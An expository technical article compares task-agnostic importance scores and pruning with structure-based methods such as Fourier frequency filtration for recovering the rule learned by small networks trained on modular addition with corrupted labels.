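# Recovering what a trained network has learned: prior knowledge of the task versus general-purpose methods

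## What it means to extract knowledge from a network, and what a method can assume

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training runs the function on examples, measures the error and changes each number slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, and very often nobody knows it. A network that has learned to do arithmetic or forecast a planet's motion must contain some method for doing so, but that method is stored as thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract such knowledge in a form that people can read and check. Much of that work is now called *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside trained networks.

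Some methods require the researcher to know already roughly what kind of rule to look for, while others apply to any network on any task. It would be convenient if the general methods were enough, because the networks people most want to understand perform tasks that nobody can specify in advance.

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer on one input form a vector with one coordinate per neuron.

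### Extraction, prediction and explanation

*Extraction* means turning what a trained network has learned into a separate object, such as a rule, formula, program or smaller network, that someone can test without the original network. Running the network only shows how it behaves on the inputs tried, and its predictions can be a misleading guide to what it has learned. For example, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, recovered a nearly perfect arithmetic rule from networks whose own answers were badly wrong.

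Explaining a single output is also different from extracting what a network has learned. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and an analyst works out that the applicant's income lowered the score by 0.3. That helps the applicant, but it doesn't tell anyone what the network will do with the next application. Such figures come from *attribution* methods, which divide a network's output among its inputs or components. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, make the same distinction: attribution methods show how sensitive a decision is to parts of the input, but not what algorithm produced it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, list rule extraction among the uses of their attribution method, but a developer does the extraction by hand, studying many attributions, spotting a pattern and writing the rule.

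The question predates the present field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces it to Giles et al. (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996), who extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. A finite-state machine is a small diagram of states, with arrows showing which state each symbol leads to, so anyone can run it on a new sequence and check whether its answer is right. The researchers had decided to extract a finite-state machine before they examined the networks.

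### The general-purpose scores

A *task-agnostic method* uses no knowledge of the task's structure, though it may use data and labels. Many such methods start by giving each neuron, weight or other component an *importance score*, a number meant to measure how much the network depends on it. *Pruning* then deletes the components with the lowest scores, and those that remain are the extracted object.

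The cheapest score is weight magnitude. If $W_j$ is the set of weights on the connections into and out of neuron $j$, the score is their average size:

$$M_j = \frac{1}{|W_j|}\sum_{w \in W_j} |w|$$

This measures how strong a neuron's connections are. It needs no data, which is also its weakness, because a neuron with large weights may rarely be active.

Gradient times input brings in the data. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output as a single number and $x_i$ for one input feature, or for one activation if the question is about neurons:

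$$G_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to $x_i$, so the product estimates how much $x_i$ contributes if the slope stays the same as $x_i$ goes to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the estimates add up to the output only when the function is linear. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-neuron example in which the score fails. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

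Their remedy is *integrated gradients*. The analyst picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. In general, the scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

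The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Let $N$ be the set of players and $v(S)$ what the subset $S$ achieves alone. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The players join one at a time, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in the winnings when player $i$ joins, over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the input features as the players and the expected prediction as the winnings. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times its deviation from its mean, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

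The players can also be neurons. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, switched off combinations of neurons in small networks that classify handwritten digits and computed each neuron's Shapley value for accuracy. They compared these values with weight magnitude, which takes less computation. In networks with about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the fewest that could do the task well, weight magnitude had almost no correlation with the Shapley value. The correlation was high when training included a penalty on large weights, especially the kind that drives most weights to zero. The penalty also affected how much accuracy depended on the top-scoring neurons. In networks of 200 hidden neurons, removing the top 40 cut accuracy to chance if the network had trained with a penalty, and only to about 50% if it had not. How well a small set of neurons can represent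 the whole network therefore depends partly on its training.

Shapley values take a lot of computation. For Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose layers contain 256 sub-networks in total, Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 joining orders, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. They also state that the values measure what each unit contributes but don't explain how it does so.

### What "task-agnostic" leaves in

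These formulas are task-agnostic in the sense that none of them contains anything specific to arithmetic, planets or grammar, but they still rest on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each variable half, because the output rises only when the second variable is added, and either variable can be second. Under both methods the credit adds up to the full change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

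Sarpong and Commey generalise from cases of this kind: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They identify five choices an analyst may have to make: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between the reference and the actual input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass backwards through the layers. These choices matter in practice. In an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, which Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues also implies that no method can meet every reasonable demand at once.

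Two further assumptions are easier to miss. Anyone who scores neurons assumes that the neuron is the right unit. Data can also supply a good deal of knowledge about the task, even if nobody describes the task's structure. Liu and Lu ranked neurons with a general-purpose score, but they chose how many to keep by measuring accuracy on correctly labeled examples. This way of choosing is still task-agnostic in the sense used here, but it requires correct labels.

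### How much structure to assume

A *structural prior* is an assumption the researcher makes, before examining the network, about the form of the solution it has learned. These priors vary widely in strength.

The weakest kind concerns only statistical form. A researcher may suppose that what matters in a layer is *low-rank*, meaning that it lies along a few directions in the space of activations, or that it is *sparse*, meaning that only a few of many possible features are present at once. The *sparse autoencoder* builds on sparsity. It is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies one to a transformer trained on neural recordings, uses this version:

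$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $b$ is an offset that the autoencoder learns. The vector $z$ is longer than $x$, and the TopK step keeps its $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and training pushes the autoencoder towards directions that let it rebuild $x$ using only $k$ of them. Training doesn't specify what the features mean. A person or another model works that out afterwards by inspecting the inputs on which each feature is active.

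A researcher who knows something about the task can assume a *basis*, which is a set of coordinates in which the solution should look simple, or a *symmetry*, which is a change to the input that should not change the answer. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, the natural coordinates are the Fourier basis, a set of waves that repeat around the circle. With this assumption, the researcher knows where to look but still has to find which frequencies the network uses and how it combines them.

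A list of *named variables with labels* is more demanding still. The researcher supposes that the network represents, say, the contents of each square of a game board, collects the true values for many positions, and trains a *probe*, a small model that reads the variable from the activations. The usual probe is linear, $\hat{y} = a^\top h + c$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $a$ and $c$ are fitted to the labels while the network stays fixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Sawant and Krejčí stress, not how the network uses it to produce its output, or whether it uses it at all.

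At the far end, the researcher starts with a *complete candidate algorithm*. For the sum of three numbers, it might be "add the first two, then add the third". An *alignment map* specifies which internal values of the network represent which variables of the algorithm, in this case the sum of the first two numbers. Experiments then test whether the network behaves as this mapping predicts. This is closer to confirming a hypothesis than to discovering one, and a researcher without a good candidate can't begin.

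### Choosing neurons and choosing directions

A network with two neurons is enough to show why the form of the search matters as well as the quality of the score. Let the activations be

$$h_1 = s + n, \qquad h_2 = s - n$$

where $s$ carries the rule and $n$ is noise that the network memorised from bad examples. The output is

$$y = 1.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 = 2s + n$$

The first neuron has the larger outgoing weight. The output is linear in the activations, so with zero as the baseline, gradient times activation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all assign the neurons contributions of $1.5\,h_1$ and $0.5\,h_2$. If $s$ and $n$ vary independently around zero, the two activations have the same spread, and the root-mean-square contribution of the first neuron is three times that of the second. Over the data as a whole, these general-purpose scores all rank $h_1$ above $h_2$.

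Pruning therefore keeps $h_1$ and deletes $h_2$, which leaves $1.5s + 1.5n$. This is worse than the original output because the rule used to have twice the weight of the noise, and now their weights are equal. Suppose the task is to report the sign of $s$, and an input has $s = 1$ and $n = -1.2$. The full network computes $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$, which has the correct sign, but the pruned network computes $1.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.3$, which does not.

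A better score would not help, because selection can only return neurons, and no neuron here holds the rule by itself. Keeping $h_2$, the only other neuron, gives $0.5s - 0.5n$, which is just as evenly mixed. The rule is held by a direction that combines the two neurons, since their average $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ equals $s$. Replacing both activations with this average makes the output $1.5s + 0.5s = 2s$, which is the full rule without the noise.

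Principal component analysis, a purely statistical method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, can find that direction when $s$ and $n$ have different variances. It returns the sum and the difference of the two neurons, but it ranks them by variance, so the noise comes first if it is larger, and nothing in the activations shows which of the two is the rule. If the variances are equal, it finds no preferred direction. Someone who knows that the rule stays the same when the two neurons swap places, while the noise changes sign, can use this symmetry to write down the average without looking at any data. A few correct values of $s$ would also be enough, since a linear probe fitted to them recovers the same average.

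This example is designed to make pruning fail. If the network had put $s$ in one neuron and $n$ in the other, pruning would have worked perfectly, provided the score picked the right neuron. Whether real networks mix quantities this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks. Mixed neurons are common enough to have a name, *polysemantic* neurons. Sawant and Krejčí describe these neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, as a main obstacle to reading networks one neuron at a time.

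### How to tell whether an extraction succeeded

The simplest test is the extracted object's *accuracy on unseen data*. If the training labels contained errors, the test labels must be correct, or a smaller network that has kept only the memorised mistakes could pass. A report should also give the original network's accuracy on the same data, because an extracted rule may do better than its source. Accuracy alone does not show that a rule reflects what the network learned, because a textbook formula for modular addition scores 100% regardless of the network.

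*Intervention* addresses that gap. The experimenter changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. In the two-neuron network, adding a small amount $\delta$ to both activations raises $s$ by $\delta$ and should raise the output by $2\delta$, which it does. Adding $\delta$ to $h_1$ and subtracting it from $h_2$ changes only $n$ and leaves $s$ the same, yet the output still changes by $\delta$. So the direction for $s$ is a faithful extraction of the rule, but the claim that the network computes only the rule is false. Accuracy on clean data could not have separated these two claims. Most attribution scores can't replace this test because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, they measure associations relative to a chosen reference and become causal only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

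The extraction method itself may have supplied the result. The *untrained-network control* checks for this by running the same extraction on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Using the standard analyses of the day, they found that parts of its brain predicted social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. A well-known example is guided backpropagation, an attribution method for images. Sarpong and Commey recount the finding of Adebayo and colleagues that its pictures look much the same after the network's weights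 are replaced with random ones. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states a similar result for the type of network behind current language models.

A related control randomises part of the extraction method and leaves the network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe read concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the experimenters edited features to change the output. Editing features is a form of intervention, so the last result suggests that an intervention score means little without the same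 score for a random baseline. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known features, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations well without finding most of the true features.

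## Modular addition with wrong labels: a Fourier filter against neuron scores

Modular addition suits a comparison between general-purpose methods and methods that assume a structure, because a researcher can list every possible input, compute every correct answer and corrupt an exact share of the training labels. Liu and Lu (May 2026) trained small networks to add modulo 113. Each network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, from 0 to 112, and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs formed the training set, 20% the validation set and 30% the test set. Liu and Lu then replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random wrong answers and left the validation and test labels correct.

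At 80% noise, about 1,280 training pairs have the right answer and about 5,110 have a wrong one. The training data still contain strong evidence for the rule because the wrong answers are spread across many different errors. The right answer accounts for 20% of the labels, while any particular error, such as an answer that is 7 too high, accounts for only about 0.7%.

The networks have one hidden layer of between 17 and 4,097 neurons. Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights: $u$ has a weight for every value of $a$, $v$ has one for every value of $b$, and $w$ has one for every possible answer. The network's score for the answer $k$ is

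$$f_k(a,b) = \sum_m w_{m,k}\,\phi(u_{m,a} + v_{m,b}) + \mu_k$$

where $m$ runs over the neurons, $\phi$ is the activation function (usually ReLU) and $\mu_k$ is an output bias. The answer with the highest score is the network's answer. A single neuron always changes the scores in the same pattern, which is its list $w$, and the inputs only determine how strongly it does so. No neuron can add by itself.

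Networks above a certain width memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones. Beyond that width, larger networks did better on unseen pairs, but they still did poorly when many of the training labels were wrong. Liu and Lu wanted to know whether these networks had failed to learn addition, or had learned it but answered badly because they had also memorised the wrong labels.

### The cosine solution

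Their filter relies on a result about a simpler network, in which $\phi(z) = z^2$. This network has an exact solution for modular addition. In every neuron, all three lists of weights are cosine waves of the same frequency:

$$u_i = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega i}{P} + \varphi_a\Big), \quad v_j = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega j}{P} + \varphi_b\Big), \quad w_k = \lambda\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega k}{P} + \varphi_c\Big)$$

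Here $P$ is the modulus and $\lambda$ is the height of the waves. The frequency $\omega$ is a whole number from 1 to $(P-1)/2$, and it gives the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and $P$. The phases determine where the waves peak, and they must satisfy

$$\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c$$

Liu and Lu restate a theorem by Morwani and colleagues. If a sufficiently wide network of this kind separates right from wrong answers by the largest possible margin, all its neurons have this form, and every frequency appears in at least one of them.

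The phase condition is a form of addition. For example, if $\omega = 1$ and $u$ and $v$ peak at 20 and 30, then $w$ must peak at 50.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, multiply the solution out to show why it works. Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the three angles inside the cosines, at the inputs $a$ and $b$ and the candidate answer $k$. Leaving aside the constant $\lambda$, one neuron adds $(\cos A + \cos B)^2 \cos C$ to the score of $k$. The square contains the product $2\cos A\cos B$, which equals $\cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$. Multiplying $\cos(A+B)$ by $\cos C$ then gives, among other terms,

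$$\tfrac12\cos(A+B-C) = \tfrac12\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\omega(a+b-k)}{P} + \varphi_a + \varphi_b - \varphi_c\Big)$$

The phase condition makes the three phases cancel, so this term is largest when $k$ is the correct answer. Every other term in the expansion still depends on the phases, and these terms cancel in the sum over many neurons if the phases are spread evenly across them. For $P = 113$, summing $\cos(2\pi\omega(a+b-k)/P)$ over all 56 frequencies gives 56 for the correct answer and $-0.5$ for every wrong one.

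He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compare this to majority voting, because each neuron gives a noisy signal and only the total is reliable. They also explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency. The random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that starts out strongest and closest to the phase condition grows fastest until it dominates the neuron.

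No exact solution is known for two-layer ReLU networks, but He and colleagues give a reason to treat the quadratic network as a guide to them. ReLU can be written as $\tfrac12(z + |z|)$. When the phases vary evenly, the $z$ parts cancel across neurons and leave $|z|$, which, like $z^2$, has the same value for $z$ and $-z$. They trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then changed its activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|z|$, $z^2$ or $z^4$, but fell to chance, about 4%, with $z$ or $z^3$, which change sign when $z$ does.

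### Filtering one neuron

Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 waves, and a Fourier transform gives the strength and phase of each wave. Liu and Lu assumed that the strongest wave in each neuron carries the rule and that the others carry memorised errors. Their method, *frequency filtration*, has four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the neuron's output weights $w$ and find the strongest frequency.
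2. Remove every other frequency from $w$.
3. Keep the same frequency in $u$ and $v$ and remove the rest, even if another frequency is stronger there.
4. Do this for every neuron, then run the network with the new weights and the old output biases.

None of these steps uses a label or requires further training.

A made-up neuron for addition modulo 5, where the only frequencies are 1 and 2, shows the effect:

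| Weights | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ before | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| $u$ after | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| $v$ before | −0.65 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.81 | −1.21 |
| $v$ after | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $w$ before | −1.46 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1.11 |
| $w$ after | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

In $w$, the wave of frequency 1 has height 1.0 and the wave of frequency 2 has height 0.8, so the filter keeps frequency 1 in all three lists. Before filtering, the neuron is most active when $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, and it adds most to the score for 4, although the correct sum is 3. After filtering, it is most active when $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and it adds most to the score for 3, which is the correct sum.

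The filter removed the waves of frequency 2. It didn't need to calculate $1 + 2$, because the remaining waves already had their peaks at 1, 2 and 3. If the memorised errors had also shifted those peaks, the neuron would still be wrong after filtering.

The discarded waves form a second network, which Liu and Lu tested separately. Because ReLU is not linear, the outputs of the two networks don't add up to the output of the original. Liu and Lu acknowledge that filtration therefore doesn't strictly divide the network into a rule and its errors.

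### Scoring and selecting neurons

The alternative to filtering is to prune whole neurons, and Liu and Lu tried two importance scores. The *inverse participation ratio*, which Doshi and colleagues had already used for this purpose, measures how periodic a neuron is. If $\tilde w_m$ is the Fourier transform of the output weights of neuron $m$, then

$$\mathrm{IPR}_m = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde w_{m,k}|^4}{\big(\sum_k |\tilde w_{m,k}|^2\big)^2}$$

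The ratio is high when one frequency has most of the strength and low when all frequencies are about equally strong. Filtering raises the modulo-5 neuron's ratio from 0.26 to 0.50. A pure cosine wave also scores 0.50, because it occupies two entries of the transform. Anyone who ranks neurons by this ratio already assumes that the rule consists of waves.

*Neuron strength* makes no such assumption:

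$$\mathrm{Str}_m = \max_k |w_{m,k}| \;\cdot\; \phi\big(\max_i |u_{m,i}| + \max_j |v_{m,j}|\big)$$

This is an upper limit on how much the neuron can change any score. For the modulo-5 neuron, it is $1.46 \times (1.21 + 1.21)$, or about 3.5. Neuron strength also applies to tasks such as modular multiplication, where the useful weights don't look like waves in the ordinary order of the numbers. However, a high strength doesn't show whether a neuron contributes to the rule or to memorised errors.

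The selection algorithm is the same for both scores. It sorts the neurons from highest to lowest score, then builds a network from the top neuron, another from the top two, and so on up to the full network. It measures each network's accuracy on the validation set and keeps the most accurate one. A second pass works up from the bottom of the ranking to find the smallest group of low-scoring neurons that reproduces the wrong labels to a chosen level of accuracy.

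### Results

The Fourier filter worked far better than selecting neurons by score. Even after training with 80% wrong labels, the filtered networks were almost perfect on unseen pairs. The network made from the waves the filter discarded still reproduced most of the wrong labels and did poorly on unseen pairs. So the original networks had learned addition, but the memorised errors had hidden it.

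Filtration also improved networks trained without noise, networks with quadratic activations and networks trained on subtraction. Liu and Lu measured the phases remaining after filtration and found that $\varphi_a + \varphi_b$ was close to $\varphi_c$ in the addition networks, as the cosine solution requires. In ReLU networks, the match generally worsened as noise increased.

Liu and Lu also tried a looser version of the filter on a Transformer. They kept the 20 strongest frequencies in the final weight matrix, which converts internal activations into scores for the answers, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, while accuracy on correctly labelled training pairs fell from 100% to 98.1%. The share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. Random guessing would reproduce less than 1% of them, so the 20 remaining frequencies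 still retain much of the memorised noise. The result suggests that filtration can work beyond two-layer networks, but the separation is much less clean.

Selecting neurons brought a smaller gain and helped most when the noise was light. The inverse participation ratio and neuron strength performed about equally well on addition, partly because the more periodic neurons also tended to be stronger, so both scores ranked the same neurons highly.

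Liu and Lu then combined the two approaches by filtering only the neurons selected by neuron strength. This worked better than selection alone but much worse than filtering the whole network. They conclude that the rule is spread over many neurons, including those that selection discards.

A second reason for the shortfall may be that the cosine solution needs many neurons for its unwanted terms to cancel. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) built networks for addition modulo 97 out of perfect waves, without any training. The most accurate design for ReLU scored 44% with 64 neurons, 80% with 128 and 98% with 256. A subset of neurons can therefore do badly even if every neuron in it is flawless. Discarding a neuron to remove its memorised errors also removes a wave that helps cancel the other neurons' unwanted terms.

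### An earlier case in which pruning worked

Doshi and colleagues had got a much better result from pruning in 2023. Their networks had 500 neurons with quadratic activations and learned addition modulo 97 from half of all pairs, with 35% of the training labels corrupted. Doshi and colleagues averaged the inverse participation ratio over all three lists of weights, whereas Liu and Lu used only the output weights. The neurons fell into two clear groups, one highly periodic and the other hardly periodic.

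When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network gradually stopped reproducing the corrupted labels and remained accurate on unseen pairs. When they started with the most periodic neurons, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the labels it had memorised. In this case, the rule and the errors were largely in different neurons, so pruning could separate them.

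The two experiments differ in activation function, noise level and training method, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Liu and Lu suggest that ReLU gives a network more freedom to store errors in neurons that also carry the rule. The problem was also easier in the 2023 experiment, because the networks were close to 100% accurate on unseen pairs before any pruning. The rule already determined their answers to those pairs, so pruning removed the memorised errors without having to recover a rule that wasn't visible in the outputs.

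Doshi and colleagues also found that these networks' scores on corrupted training examples had two peaks, one at the wrong label and a lower one at the correct answer. *Reason to Rote*, by Du, Mondorf and colleagues, found something similar in language models trained with noisy labels on four-digit addition and two-step reasoning. The models still computed the intermediate results of the reasoning even when they gave a memorised wrong answer. It may therefore be fairly common for networks that memorise errors to contain a hidden rule as well.

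Whether the rule and the errors share neurons seems to vary more. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues report distinct sets of neurons for memorization and generalization in a GPT-2 model and a Llama model. They could push the models towards either behaviour by intervening on those neurons.

Besides extraction, *weight decay*, a standard training penalty on large weights, was another general-purpose remedy in the 2023 experiment. With enough weight decay, the networks gave the correct answer even for training pairs with a wrong label. This method requires no knowledge of waves or addition, but someone has to apply it during training, so it doesn't help a researcher who receives a finished network.

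### Replacing the weights with ideal waves

In March 2026, two months before Liu and Lu's paper, Swaroop tested a more drastic method than filtration. The networks had 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of all pairs, with up to 30% of the training labels wrong. Swaroop repeated the experiment with 15 random starting points.

The input weights in these networks were closer to square waves than to cosines, with most values near a high or low level and sharp jumps between them. Swaroop reduced each neuron's 291 weights to four numbers: the strongest frequency in $u$ and one phase from each of $u$, $v$ and $w$. Using these numbers, Swaroop replaced all the trained weights with perfect square waves for the inputs and a perfect cosine for the output, all with a height of 1 and no biases.

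| Wrong training labels | Trained network | Rebuilt from the final network | Rebuilt from the early network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

At 30% noise, the trained network got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, worse than the 1.03% expected from guessing, while the rebuilt network got 95.8% right. The exact shape of the waves made little difference. With cosines in place of the square waves, the rebuilt network still got 94.3% of unseen pairs right.

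The last column concerns *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data quickly but becomes accurate on unseen data only much later. Swaroop saved a copy of each network when it first reached 99% accuracy on the training labels. These copies were at most 0.1% accurate on unseen pairs at every noise level, but rebuilding the copies of networks trained on correct labels raised this to about 85%. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present in the network rather than creating it.

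Swaroop also ran the untrained-network control that Liu and Lu's paper lacks. Rebuilding from completely random weights gave chance accuracy, about 1 in 97, so the wave form alone can't produce addition.

### Knowledge of the task, or a better place to cut?

Liu and Lu conclude from their comparison that extraction "may require domain-specific structural priors rather than generic neuron-importance scores". Their experiments support the claim against generic scores well, since ranking neurons by such a score recovers only a small part of what these networks have learned.

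The positive half is harder to establish, because filtration and neuron strength differ in two ways. Filtration uses knowledge about waves, and it also removes part of every neuron, whereas selection keeps or removes neurons whole. The inverse participation ratio makes it possible to pull these differences apart, since it uses knowledge about waves but still selects whole neurons:

| | Keeps or removes whole neurons | Removes part of each neuron |
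|---|---|---|
| Assumes waves | Inverse participation ratio: small gain | Frequency filtration: almost perfect |
| Doesn't assume waves | Neuron strength: small gain | No search for directions tried |

The inverse participation ratio, which uses knowledge of the Fourier structure, did not do clearly better than neuron strength on addition. That knowledge helped only when Liu and Lu used it to separate the rule from the noise within individual neurons. As in the earlier two-neuron example, even a perfect ranking of neurons is of little use when the rule and the noise share the same neurons.

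The comparison can't show whether the cut has to follow the Fourier waves. Testing that would require a method that searches for useful directions in the weights or activations without assuming what they look like, and Liu and Lu didn't try one.

A simple, common approach keeps the few strongest directions and discards the others. It would probably fail on Liu and Lu's wide networks, because all 56 frequencies have similar strength after filtration. Each frequency takes up two dimensions, so the learned rule fills 112 of the 113 dimensions available to the output weights, leaving no small set of strong directions to keep.

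An algorithm that looked for sparsity would have a better chance. Each neuron's rule consists of one wave, so every neuron is simple in some shared set of coordinates, which an algorithm might find by examining thousands of neurons together. Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson's *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* gives this idea some indirect support. In its analysis, label noise at first slows the growth of the first-layer weights but largely preserves their directions. Later in training, the clean and noisy examples make the directions diverge, so it is uncertain how much such an algorithm would find in a finished network.

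One of Liu and Lu's experiments comes close to filling the gap. After training, they replaced ReLU with $z^2$ or with a reversed ReLU, $\max(-z, 0)$. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or rose, and the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong labels, so the change separated part of the rule from the noise. The change uses no frequencies or labels, but it relies on a guess that the rule works equally well when the sum inside each neuron changes sign and that the memorised errors don't. This guess about symmetry is still a structural prior, but a much weaker one than a full set of waves.

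Selection also has the advantage of a validation set of about 2,550 correctly labelled pairs. At 80% noise, this is twice as many correct labels as the network saw in training. Filtration uses none of them and still performs much better, which makes its success more impressive. But selection uses these labels only to choose how many neurons to keep. A general-purpose method that used them to fit a direction or retrain some weights might have gained far more from them. The experiment therefore shows the limits of this form of selection more clearly than the limits of task-agnostic methods in general.

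### What the waves supply and what the network supplies

Swaroop's untrained networks, built from perfect waves, help measure how much of the recovered rule comes from the assumed wave form. Swaroop chose $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$ at random for each neuron and set $\varphi_c$ to their sum. With 256 neurons, this gave 98.5% accuracy, compared with the 95.8% recovered from networks trained with 30% noise. Perfect waves and the phase condition are therefore enough to solve the task, and starting from a trained network added no accuracy.

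However, Swaroop did not impose the phase condition when rebuilding the trained networks. The three phases were taken separately from the trained weights, and their agreement came from the network. The control with random weights failed because random phases don't agree.

Liu and Lu's subtraction networks are further evidence that the filter does not supply addition itself. The filter is exactly the same for both tasks, but after training on subtraction the remaining phases satisfy $\varphi_a - \varphi_b \approx \varphi_c$, and the filtered network subtracts. The filter supplies a family of possible rules, which also includes rules such as $a + b + 5$, and the network's phases determine which rule it computes.

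That is some information, but not much. A researcher willing to assume this family could find the rule without any network by counting how many training labels each member matches. In Liu and Lu's noisiest training set, $a + b$ matches about 1,280 labels, while $a + b + 5$ matches only about 46. Filtration is useful on this task because it reveals what the network contains, but it would not help anyone discover modular addition.

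The waves account for more of the recovered accuracy in the early networks than in the final ones. When the early networks had only memorised their training data, none of the ReLU neurons that Swaroop examined counted as periodic. Their average score on Swaroop's measure of periodicity was 2.6, and random weights usually score between 2 and 3. Swaroop also rebuilt the early networks with their learned heights and biases. For networks trained on correct labels, this reduced accuracy from 85% to 55%, so about 30 percentage points of the recovered accuracy came from replacing learned values with ideal ones. For the final networks, the same change made almost no difference, even at 30% noise, where accuracy was 95.1% with the learned values and 95.8% with the ideal ones.

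The early phases contain a trace of the rule, since random weights give only chance accuracy. But the evidence is too weak to show that the algorithm is already there before grokking. At that stage, Swaroop found something closer to a faint pattern, which becomes an accurate algorithm once someone who knows the solution cleans it up.

Swaroop's method also failed on networks whose activation function was tanh, a smooth curve that rises from $-1$ to 1. These networks, trained on correct labels, reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, and about 251 of their 256 neurons had strongly periodic weights. But the rebuilt networks scored 0.8%, no better than guessing. The phases satisfied the usual condition in some neurons, but in others $\varphi_c$ was off by exactly half a turn, so $w$ had a trough where the condition predicts a peak.

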